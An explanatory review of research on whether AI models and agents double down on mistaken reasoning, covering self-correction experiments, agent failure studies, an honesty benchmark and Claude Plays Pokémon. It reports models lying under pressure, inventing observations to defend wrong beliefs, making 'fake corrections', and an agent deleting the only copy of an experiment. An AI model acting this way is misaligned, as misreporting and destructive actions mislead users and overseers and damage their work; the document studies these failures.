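# Whether AI Systems Double Down on Mistaken Reasoning, and Why Errors Persist

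## What does it mean for an AI system to double down on a mistake?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make a mistake and then build on it, defend it or repeat it, even though the text they are working from already contains the evidence against it. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in single mathematics problems, long tasks that a model carries out with software tools, and conversations with people. They also study the opposite failure, in which a model drops a correct answer as soon as somebody objects.

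A conversation from September 2026 shows the behaviour on a small scale. A content creator who goes by Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen", and it answered three. It then spelled the word out, giving all four e's, and concluded, "Those are three e's." *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026), a report for the news site Futurism, recounts that Husk objected repeatedly but the voice mode did not change its count. At about the fifth objection it replied "Alright", but when Husk asked whether that meant agreement, it said, "No, it's still three."

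In the same clip, the voice mode said its underlying model was GPT-6. An OpenAI employee corrected this in a reply to Husk, saying that ChatGPT Voice was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can delegate to more powerful models but had not done so here. Husk asked why a user's pushback would not trigger delegation, and the employee called that a "good point". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes GPT-Live as a model that listens and speaks at the same time and passes questions needing web search or deeper reasoning to a stronger model in the background. The clip shows a fast conversational model working alone, so it is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026, and it doesn't show how often any system behaves this way. But it is a clean example of doubling down, because the model had produced the correct spelling itself and needed no outside fact to correct the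 count.

### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step the model reads its context, meaning all the text so far, including whatever it has itself written, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) puts the procedure in a formula, which written out reads:

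P(x₁, x₂, …, x_N) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

Suppose that after the words "The number of e's is" a model gives "four" a probability of 0.55 and "three" a probability of 0.40. If sampling picks "three", as it will about two times in five, the model conditions every later token on "three", and the text doesn't show how close the choice was. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, cites several studies in which early inputs disproportionately influence a model's later reasoning, much as the first number people see tends to anchor their estimates.

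This procedure never erases a token. As Diab (2026) writes in *Reviser*, "a mistake can only be followed by more text". *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) includes a puzzle about a pencil priced $2 higher than a pen, with a total of $2.50 for the two. The prompt asks for the price of the pen first and the explanation afterwards. The tempting answer is 50 cents, but the right one is 25. A model that has already written "50 cents" may well find the right price while explaining, but the wrong figure is still in its context, and it can only add a sentence withdrawing its answer or adjust the explanation to arrive at 50.

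The inability to erase text is at most part of the problem, because a model also has to recognise that something needs erasing. A few experimental models can revise what they have written, with mixed results. Diab's Reviser writes with a cursor that can insert, move and delete, and its training included typing a wrong token and removing it at once. The resulting models are very small. They delete an accidentally repeated token 85 to 87% of the time and a correct token only 1 to 4% of the time, but they rarely catch a wrong word that looks plausible. Diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several passes, also have the means to revise earlier words. According to *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the standard versions do not do so reliably, because they are trained to fill blanks and not directly trained to tell which of the words already visible are wrong.

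### Reasoning models and agents

Most current systems write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain consists of ordinary tokens in the context, so the model can make a mistake in it and withdraw that mistake before answering. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach with large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science, but notes that the chains can be irrelevant or repetitive.

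The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's own attempts and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model this way, reports that the model's use of the word "wait" rose suddenly during training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the points where the model reconsiders what it has written. Because the model cannot erase earlier text, it corrects a mistake by writing further text that takes it back.

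An agent is a model that acts step by step through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and sees the result of each action. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe each step as a thought, an action and an observation. The runs they collected averaged 28 steps on software repairs and 33 on tasks in a computer terminal, and the longest reached 200. Unlike a chain of thought, an agent's run includes evidence from outside the model, such as a failed test or an error message. But an agent also has many more steps in which to build on a mistake. Bengio and colleagues list recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of the systems they reviewed.

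The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies an agent's tools, notes and prompts. *SIA* (2026) uses "scaffold" (or "harness") to mean every part of an agent that is fixed code, including the standing instructions and the routines that pass the model's requests to its tools. Two agents can therefore run the same model but give it different evidence.

### Error, persistence and lying

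Song and colleagues define a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from logical coherence, relevance to the context or factual correctness. This definition is sensible for a survey, but because it is based only on the response, it groups together several kinds of behaviour that have different causes and probably different remedies.

The simplest case is making an error. In July 2026, within a day of GPT-Live-1's release, Husk asked the model how many e's are in "seventeen". It answered "two", and Husk ended the conversation, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker*. The answer was wrong, but the exchange doesn't show how the model would have responded to an objection.

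An error can also go unnoticed throughout a piece of work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an evaluation of agents on 100 research tasks, describes a run in which an agent had to measure the error in a weather model's five-day forecasts. The forecasts lay on a grid of 240 longitudes by 121 latitudes. When averaging the squared errors, the agent's code divided by 121 instead of 240. This made the average about 1.98 times too large, and its square root, the figure the task required, about 1.41 times too large (37.9 metres instead of 26.9). After an earlier crash, the agent had corrected the numerator of the same fraction but forgotten the denominator. The mistake inflated every forecasting system's error by the same factor, so comparisons between systems were still correct, and the agent found nothing suspicious when it reviewed its work.

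Defending a mistake is different again, because the model has to produce new reasons for it. Bengio and colleagues give a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The answer is coffee. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube", then explained line by line how this fitted the riddle. For the line about darkness, it wrote that a sugar cube is white but appears dark once it is in coffee or tea. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before leaning towards the beans.

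Models can also repeat a mistake in a loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave a small reasoning model a school contest problem about counting the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that form a number divisible by 22. The model correctly split the condition into divisibility by 2 and by 11, but made a mistake applying the rule for 11 and eventually reached a contradiction. It started over, made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction, and repeated the cycle several more times. On another problem, the same model got stuck restating a true fact, so looping alone doesn't show that a model has made an error.

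*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is contested, so the paper treats as a belief whatever a model answers consistently when it is not under pressure. The test pressures a model to state a falsehood, asks it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and compares the answers. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model has lied if it gives this figure when asked neutrally but drafts a press statement putting the rate below 5%, whereas a model that had the rate wrong all along is only inaccurate.

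Among 27 models from 2025 or earlier, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). One of the benchmark's six categories is called "Doubling Down", and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it as a test of whether a model sticks to a falsehood it generated earlier. The phrase is usually broader and also covers sincere mistakes.

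In its headline, Futurism accuses ChatGPT of trying to "gaslight" its user, which implies a lie, but there is little evidence of one. When Husk asked the question in July without any argument, the same voice model answered "two", so nothing suggests that it had a settled belief in four and was hiding it in September. By Ren and colleagues' method, a model whose answers vary like this under neutral questioning would count as having no belief. However, this comparison rests on only two conversations, and OpenAI may have changed the model between them.

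### When holding on is a fault

Persistence means continuing with a mistaken belief or plan after evidence against it is available. A model that gets the date of a battle wrong is mistaken but not persistent if nothing in its context bears on the date. Rahman and colleagues apply a similar rule to agents. Their annotators mark a step as an error only if it was a real decision, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from every path that could still solve the task. Two annotators working independently agreed fairly well on where the first such step fell, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

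Whether evidence was "available" can be hard to decide. In the "seventeen" conversation the evidence was very plain, and in the contest problem the model had derived the contradiction itself. The weather calculation is less clear. The message from the earlier crash had displayed the grid's dimensions, 240 and 121, so the evidence was in the agent's context, but nothing drew attention to it. Strictly speaking, this is persistence too. Anyone measuring how often models persist has to decide how conspicuous the evidence must be, and will get a higher rate if they count cases like this one.

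A model doubles down when it persists in a mistake and produces new claims or arguments to support it. The sugar cube answer is an example, since the riddle's wording was the evidence against it and the remark about coffee was a new argument for it. The voice mode also doubled down when it used the spelling as proof of its count, whereas a bare "It's still three" is only persistence. Researchers call it snowballing when defending the mistake leads the model to state further falsehoods that it would not otherwise state.

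Recovery means solving the task in the end despite an earlier mistake. Rahman and colleagues judge it by the final outcome, not by a return to sensible steps, because an agent can resume working correctly and still fail. Under this definition, an agent can recover without detecting the mistake if a later step happens to offset it.

Standing firm can also be the right response. If the voice mode had answered "four" and Husk had insisted on three, "It's still four" would have been the right reply even to the fifth objection. Giving way would have been caving, which means giving up a correct answer because someone objects, without new evidence. Caving is common. *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews earlier work in which simply asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. A model trained only to yield more readily would have given Husk the right count in September,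 but it would also have given up a correct count if Husk had been wrong.

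## Do reasoning models correct an early mistake as they think?

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, which leaves plenty of room to correct an early mistake. How often it does so varies widely between experiments. When researchers insert an arithmetic error into the reasoning, the better models usually fix it. But a model that misreads an image in its first steps seldom recovers, and often writes at length in support of the misreading. Much of the difference comes from the type of mistake researchers studied and where in the reasoning they looked for a correction.

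### Wrong beliefs in visual puzzles

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 visual puzzles modelled on CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs. The model sees a screenshot, clicks or drags, receives a new screenshot, and presses "Verify" to submit its answer. In one puzzle, the player has to work out which gem a runner can reach through a maze, and in another, the player turns the tiles of a photograph until the whole picture is upright. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%.

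To find out how the failures arise, Ding and colleagues collected all 293 failed attempts by three models on one version of each puzzle. The models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B) are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so their full reasoning is available. In each attempt, the team looked for the decisive wrong belief, the misreading of the screen or mistaken assumption that caused the failure. In 68% of attempts, this belief appeared within the first two steps, when the models had written a median of only 18% of their reasoning.

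The model questioned the belief in 89.4% of attempts but had given it up by the end in only 7.5%. The 89.4% includes any attempt in which the right alternative came up, even as an untested possibility. Ding and colleagues counted the model as having worked out the correct solution only if it stated all or most of that solution as its own conclusion and supported it with an observation or a calculation. Fifty-eight attempts (19.8%) met this stricter standard, but in 36 of them the model then returned to its first, wrong belief. In one of these, it calculated where a falling block would land and stated the right cell as its conclusion, but then submitted the cell it had picked at the start because it was unsure how far the block fell.

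Besides persisting in their wrong beliefs, the models doubled down by making new claims to support them. In 74% of the failed attempts, the model reported seeing something that the screenshot does not show. In 66%, it relied on supposed knowledge of how such puzzles usually work. One puzzle showed a purple ball on top of a red cylinder and asked for the three toys directly behind the cylinder. Qwen3.8-Max noticed that if the ball was on top, exactly three toys remained behind the cylinder, as the puzzle required. It then wrote that toys are never stacked in such CAPTCHAs, although nothing on the page says so, and selected the ball as one of the three.

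The 74% figure needs some care because the labels do not distinguish making up evidence to defend a conclusion from repeatedly misreading an image. According to Ding and colleagues, the most common kind of invented observation was a second look that repeated the first misreading. In the maze puzzle, for instance, Qwen3.8-Max reported three times that it saw an open path where there was an unbroken wall. A model would write the same thing if its image processing gave the same wrong result each time.

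Invented observations also became more common as the reasoning got longer, appearing in 58% of the shortest quarter of attempts and 85% of the longest quarter. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that models use long reasoning to defend the belief instead of checking it. But an attempt counts if it contains a single invented observation, so the share would rise with length even if the models invented things at a constant rate per page.

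### What a sample of failures leaves out

The 293 attempts include none in which a model formed a wrong belief, corrected it and then solved the puzzle, so the sample can include only corrections that came too late or were not enough. It is therefore unsurprising that in almost all the attempts that ended with the correct belief, the model recognized its error only after the screen showed that the puzzle was lost. The 7.5% figure is therefore not the rate at which these models abandon wrong beliefs.

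That rate can be at most about 28%. The three models each played 125 puzzles, making 375 attempts, of which 82 succeeded. If all 82 had begun with a wrong belief and dropped it, the models would have given up 104 wrong beliefs out of 375. The true rate is probably well below this, since some successful attempts must have been right from the start. Looking only at failures therefore exaggerates the problem, but these three models did hold on to most of their wrong beliefs.

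Another weakness is that a model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, did the labelling with access to the correct solution. One of the researchers checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 92%, but a reviewer may be more likely to accept an existing label than to choose the same one independently.

The findings may not carry over to other models either. Ding and colleagues reran the puzzles with four closed models at every available level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6% of the puzzles at the lowest level and 74.4% at the highest. Between the same two levels, GPT-6 Astra improved by 16 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol by 24, but Gemini 3.8 Flash solved about a third of the puzzles or slightly fewer at every level. It is unclear whether Sonnet improved by correcting more of its wrong beliefs or by forming fewer of them, because the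 researchers analyzed beliefs only in the three open-weight models.

### How well the first step predicts the answer

In mathematics, too, models are less likely to reach the right answer after an early mistake. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, gave two small open models 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest, and collected 64 solutions to each. They cut every chain of thought at the first "Alternatively" and made the model answer immediately from that opening step. When this early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full chain was 40% lower on average. The correlation between early and final correctness was 0.60.

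When Liao and colleagues sorted the problems by difficulty, the drop was still 33% among the easiest and 43% among the hardest. Difficulty therefore seems to explain at most part of the drop, even though a hard problem makes both answers more likely to be wrong. A stronger objection is that the experiment partly measures how far the model had got, since a first step that breaks off halfway through a sound calculation will yield a wrong early answer without containing any mistake.

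Liao and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they controlled the error themselves. They took the closing summary of a correct solution, deleted the sentences that announced the answer, and used the rest as the opening of a new chain. In one version they also changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. This lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 94.8% to 28.5%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 71.4% to 37.0%. The rest of the reasoning was still correct, so the models could have caught the altered number by repeating the last calculation. However, the researchers followed the summary with the word "Alternatively", which nudges a model to try a new approach rather than check the old one.

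Larger models seem less vulnerable. For the LaBoR benchmark, Liao and colleagues collected 53 contest problems, each with a faulty first step from the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept only faulty steps from which neither that model nor a 14-billion-parameter one had recovered. When they made eight models continue from the faulty step, most lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy, but the most accurate, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. The problems were so hard that even this model solved only 47.2% of them, so the less accurate models had fewer points to lose.

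### Errors planted in the reasoning

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted simpler errors. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had a second model insert a mistake, and made the first model continue as though it had written the mistake itself. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, first calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and corrected the rate.

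Most models did not consistently correct an early mistake. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with and without a planted error, for school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH-500).

| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
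| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 are the two reasoning models, but R1 is also by far the largest of the seven models, so its lead can't be credited to reasoning training alone. QwQ's ability to recover depended on the style of the opening. When it had to continue an opening written by another model, its score on the school problems fell from 66.4% to 24.0%, while R1's barely changed.

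Silver and colleagues point out that their planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, because the model would have been unlikely to write them. They also ran the models through outside providers and could not guarantee that each provider made the model continue from the altered text. If R1's provider did not, R1's score would be too high.

A larger experiment on reasoning models alone gives similarly good results. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on 600 contest problems that all nine could solve. They interrupted each chain of thought at five points, inserted a disruption, and sampled eight continuations. One problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front of it, is 12 less than nine times the original. The answer is 64. They inserted into this solution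 the false rule that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. Across seven types of disruption, the models still reached the right answer in most of their continuations on nearly all problems. Early disruptions did more damage than late ones, and larger models coped better than smaller ones.

Short expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check" played a large part in these recoveries. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase a correct chain, the new version contained fewer such expressions, and accuracy fell even though the content was the same. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions could also more than triple the length of a chain. Every model had already solved every problem, so recovery only required it to redo work that it could do. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about mistakes that models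 make because a problem is too hard for them.

The chain of thought does not always show whether a model has recovered from an error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that after an inserted error, reasoning models often write a correct final answer even though the chain before it is still wrong. Counting corrections in the visible text would miss these cases.

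All these experiments use open models because, as Liao and colleagues explain, the experimenter has to insert a faulty step into the model's own reasoning, and companies that offer closed models generally don't allow that. So there is little direct evidence about how the leading models of late 2026 handle a mistake in their own reasoning.

### After the first answer

Reasoning models commonly reach an answer and then keep thinking. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to mark each possible answer in a chain, and called the text between one answer and the next a reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer. Many of those answers were right, so this figure alone doesn't show that the models stick to their mistakes. But in most cases,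 less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The thinking after the first answer used between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The gain looks larger as a share of the wrong first answers. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues stopped the model Qwen3-8B automatically at its first answer, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. About 19% of its first answers were therefore wrong, and further thinking corrected only roughly a fifth of them, after subtracting any right answers it changed to wrong ones.

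These counts leave out every mistake that a model corrects before it first reaches an answer. Silver and von Recum planted their errors before that point, so their results are compatible with Kang's. A model can be good at catching mistakes as it reasons but poor at overturning its answer afterwards. Reinforcement learning seems to help mainly with the reasoning before the first answer. In two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after such training, the accuracy of first answers rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the extra gain from reflection rose by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

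Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, found that models corrected early mistakes even less often. They compared the first complete solution in a chain of reasoning with the later ones, using five open models on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. Their breakdown of outcomes shows that a right solution replaced a wrong first one only about 1 to 8% of the time. They also report that later solutions replaced a right first solution with a wrong one more often than the reverse, and they recommend discarding later solutions.

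That recommendation conflicts with Kang's results for the same model on the same contest. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer to each 2025 AIME problem lowered its accuracy from 70.8% to 65.0%, so the later thinking helped. The results may differ because Jiang and colleagues judged the later solutions rather than the submitted answer, and a model can write a bad alternative but still submit its original answer. Kang's test is the better guide to final answers because it measured how stopping early changed their accuracy.

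In another of Jiang's experiments, Qwen3-8B rarely corrected an error from early in its reasoning after completing a solution, even when told of the mistake. The team inserted a prompt into the model's reasoning to signal the error. While still on its first solution, the model corrected it 67.1% of the time. In most other cases it made what Jiang and colleagues call a fake correction, changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic. During later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, which leaves about 5% for real corrections.

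One reason may be that a model's second attempt tends to resemble what it would have written without seeing the first. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested this with five models and a group of human annotators. For each question, the researchers sampled several answers from a model without showing it its first attempt, and used them to estimate its typical answer. They measured how far the first attempt and the revision were from that estimate, using numerical representations of the texts' meaning. In all five models, revision moved the answer closer to the typical one, while human revisions moved very slightly away. Revising this way will fix an occasional slip if the model's typical answer is right, but will tend to bring the mistake back if the typical answer is wrong.

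### Abandoning a right path

Models also drop lines of reasoning that would have worked. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking, and it is close to the reverse of the loops in which a model keeps repeating the same steps. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview recognised at the start that two equations described ellipses and that it should look for their common points, which was a sound approach. It then kept switching direction, went through 25 lines of thought, and ended with a guess.

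Wang and colleagues measure underthinking by how much of a wrong answer comes after the first promising idea:

underthinking score = average over wrong answers of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought ÷ all tokens)

In the ellipse example, the first correct thought ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, which gives a score of 0.946. A wrong answer with no correct thought scores 0, because the model had no correct thought to abandon. Across the test problems, wrong answers contained far more changes of direction than right ones, and over 70% of wrong answers included at least one correct thought. *SmartSwitch* (2025) confirmed that hasty switching is more frequent on harder problems and in wrong answers.

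The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two other models decided which thoughts were correct, and in a check they wrongly approved about 18% of incorrect ones. If these errors were independent, even an answer with only six thoughts, all incorrect, would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one that the models approved.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that discouraged switching. For the first 600 tokens of each new thought, Wang and colleagues lowered the model's score for words such as "alternatively", which cut the odds of choosing them to about a twentieth. QwQ's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, so some of its switches had been premature. DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point, from 73.8% to 74.8%, even though it used fewer than half as many switching words, so abandoned ideas explain few of the stronger model's wrong answers.

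Underthinking and persistence can occur in the same attempt. In the 36 puzzle attempts where the model found the correct solution and then went back to the wrong one, it abandoned a correct path too early because it still held on to a wrong belief. Making the model more willing to change its mind would not obviously have helped, since it had already done so when it found the correct solution.

### Which mistakes the text can expose

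Models most reliably repair planted errors that contradict something else in the text. For example, the problem statement gives Eliza's overtime rate, and one multiplication disproves the false rule about two-digit numbers (9 × 10 is 90, not 500). A model can correct such errors by rereading or recalculating, without new evidence. Reasoning models have become good at this. On a test of locating the first error in multi-step arithmetic, von Recum and colleagues report scores of 91.0% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and 44.0% for the older GPT-4.

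But models can still go wrong when the text contains all the evidence they need. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a red herring, a short passage that looked relevant but had no bearing on the solution. Adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, although the problems still contained everything needed for the right answer. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points, models that can reason but had the feature off lost 12.8, and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9. The differences between the groups are too small to tell from chance. A modest benefit from reasoning remains possible, because the groups consist of different models and only five had no reasoning mode.

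Akimitsu's grading may explain why more thinking did not help. When asked to explain their answers, the models reasoned correctly in 57.9% of responses without the red herring and 45.9% with it. But the share of responses in which the answer followed from the stated reasoning fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%. The models set up the wrong problem and then solved it consistently, so they found no contradiction that might have made them start over.

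Each model answered every version of a question five times. When the question included the red herring, reasoning models' answers varied slightly more between runs, while models without a reasoning mode repeated the same answer slightly more often. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning keeps a model from settling on a single wrong answer. But the effect is very small, and because the runs were separate, it doesn't show that any model reconsidered its answer within a chain of thought.

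When a model misreads an image, everything it then writes about the image may be consistent, so rereading that text will not reveal the mistake. The model has to look again at the image, which is still in its context, but it does so with the same image processing that misread it the first time. Ding and colleagues found that even the strongest systems misread images. Among 380 failures by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, 57.1% came from misreading a screenshot. On the puzzles that involve moving objects or planning several moves, the model receives a new screenshot after every action, yet misreading still caused 85 of 129 failures. In one case, a model tried to straighten a crooked photograph, checked the result, judged it level and submitted it while it was still three degrees off.

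A clear signal from outside could still make a model recognize its mistake. In another puzzle, Kimi K3 had to remove toys from the path of a robot vacuum cleaner. It left a ball in place because it believed that the robot would move right once more before bouncing off the wall. The robot bounced at once and swallowed the ball, and the puzzle was lost. After the page displayed a message saying that the robot had swallowed the ball, Kimi K3 worked out that the robot had already been at the wall, a detail it had missed in the screenshot.

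## What happens after an agent's first mistake?

The results of an agent's actions can reveal a mistake that it would never find by rereading its own reasoning. Even so, in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents that had made a mistake went on to solve the task only 30.5% of the time. That average combines software repairs, where agents recovered in most runs, with work in a computer terminal, where they recovered in few.

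The team collected 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 were on terminal tasks, 565 on software repairs and 102 on analyses of biological data. The terminal and software runs used five models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so newer agents may recover more often. When the two annotators disagreed about the first mistake, a third person decided, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. Language models then read what followed each first mistake and judged, for instance, whether the agent's written reasoning ever acknowledged it.

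The annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 runs. In 69.5% of these the agent never recovered, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. In 72.6% it kept going, a broad category that covers making new errors, repeating an action unchanged, declaring the task done and never checking the work. This is a form of persistence, because the evidence against the mistake was already available. The judges did not record whether agents produced new arguments for their mistakes, so these figures don't show how often agents doubled down.

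Rahman and colleagues call the combination of not recovering, not noticing and keeping going the "failure signature". All three occurred together in 13.7% of the runs, less than the roughly 19% expected if they were unrelated (0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726). One reason is that in software, agents overlooked far more of their mistakes than in the terminal but also recovered far more often.

The figures also leave out 588 failed runs, about 43% of all failures, in which the annotators found no single decisive mistake. Those runs failed gradually through several weak decisions, so the agent had no one mistake to notice or reverse.

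An agent's first mistake was most often one of reasoning or planning, such as assuming something untrue about the code or choosing an approach that could not work. These errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes. According to the judges, most faulty actions resulted from an earlier error, and a step was much more likely to be wrong if the one before it was. An agent may therefore correct an invalid command without correcting the false assumption that led to it.

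### Why software agents recover more often

On software tasks, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes in their reasoning, but they still solved 72% of the tasks in which they had made one. On terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software tests can reveal an error the agent overlooked and confirm that it has been fixed. Terminal tasks often have no comparable check, so an agent may notice a mistake without being able to tell whether its fix worked.

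This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it directly, for example by taking the tests away from some agents. It also doesn't explain why software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had acknowledged the mistake. (This is slightly above the overall 72%, presumably because the comparison covers a different set of runs.) An agent that repairs its code after a failed test would normally write that something had gone wrong, and the judges counted such reactions as noticing, so recovery should have been more common after acknowledged mistakes. Some agents may have recovered by accident. The judges may also have missed some cases of noticing, because OpenHands, one of the three software scaffolds, does not record the agent's thoughts.

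Another possibility is that the software mistakes were less serious. The paper's figures for each domain imply that software agents solved roughly 77% of the tasks in which they made no marked mistake, about five points more than when they made one. On terminal tasks, agents solved about 50% without a marked mistake and 19% with one. Either the tests let software agents undo nearly all the damage, or many of their mistakes did little damage to begin with.

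Noticing a mistake made almost no difference on terminal tasks either. Agents recovered in 18% of the runs where they noticed and 16% of those where they did not. Most noticing happened on terminal tasks, where recovery was rare anyway, so combining the domains makes noticing appear to reduce the chance of recovery. Rahman and colleagues attribute long-task failures partly to "self-blindness", an agent's inability to see its own errors. Their comparison suggests that seeing the errors would not be enough, since an agent that knows it has gone wrong still needs a workable alternative and some way to check it. They describe the findings on recovery and on the contrast between domains as directional, because these rest on smaller samples than their other results. Only 34 science runs contained a first mistake.

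Agents seldom notice their mistakes without help. They usually noticed after an error message, and when nothing was visibly broken they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. This doesn't necessarily mean that they are attached to their earlier decisions, because models that had no part in the work also struggle to find the error. When Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models complete failed runs, the best score for locating the first mistake exactly was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks. A small verifier trained on the human labels did better.

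The end of a run is often not enough to tell what went wrong earlier. In about 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own. A run can also count as solved even though the agent caused damage. In one such run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

### A false belief about Mt. Moon

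An agent that works for days produces far more text than fits in its context, so it has to record what it has learned in notes. If it writes down a false belief, it will read that belief again long after the original evidence has left its context.

This happened repeatedly in Claude Plays Pokémon, a project by David Hershey of Anthropic. In early 2025, Hershey began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, as it tried to finish *Pokémon Red*, a children's adventure game from the 1990s. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (2025) explains that the model received pictures of the screen with an overlay, could read parts of the game's memory, and wrote a paragraph of reasoning before each move. It periodically summarised its recent actions and kept lasting information in files it could read, edit and delete. A second copy of Claude acted as a critic. According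 to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), an account by followers of the stream, it regularly analysed the main model's actions and tried to keep that model from getting stuck.

The player has to cross a cave called Mt. Moon to reach Cerulean City. Partway through, all of Claude's Pokémon fainted, so the game returned Claude to the last Pokémon Center it had visited, which was outside the cave's entrance. Claude concluded that it had come out on the far side. It added Mt. Moon to its list of completed goals and, as Engadget reports, deleted all its notes on the cave.

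From then on, Claude searched for a road from the Pokémon Center to Cerulean City. There isn't one, but the idea looked reasonable because the map labels the roads on both sides of Mt. Moon as Route 4, and Claude knew that Route 4 leads to the city. When it wandered back into the cave, it decided it had gone the wrong way and that the best way out was to lose a battle on purpose. The defeat returned it to the same Pokémon Center, which Claude treated as a success, and it began searching again. One viewer counted at least eight deliberate defeats in a row.

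Claude doubled down on its original error by repeatedly adding claims that supported it. It wrote a strategy document about losing on purpose, and in its reasoning it described an impossible route to the city as already verified. The critic reinforced the mistake by agreeing that Claude had cleared the cave.

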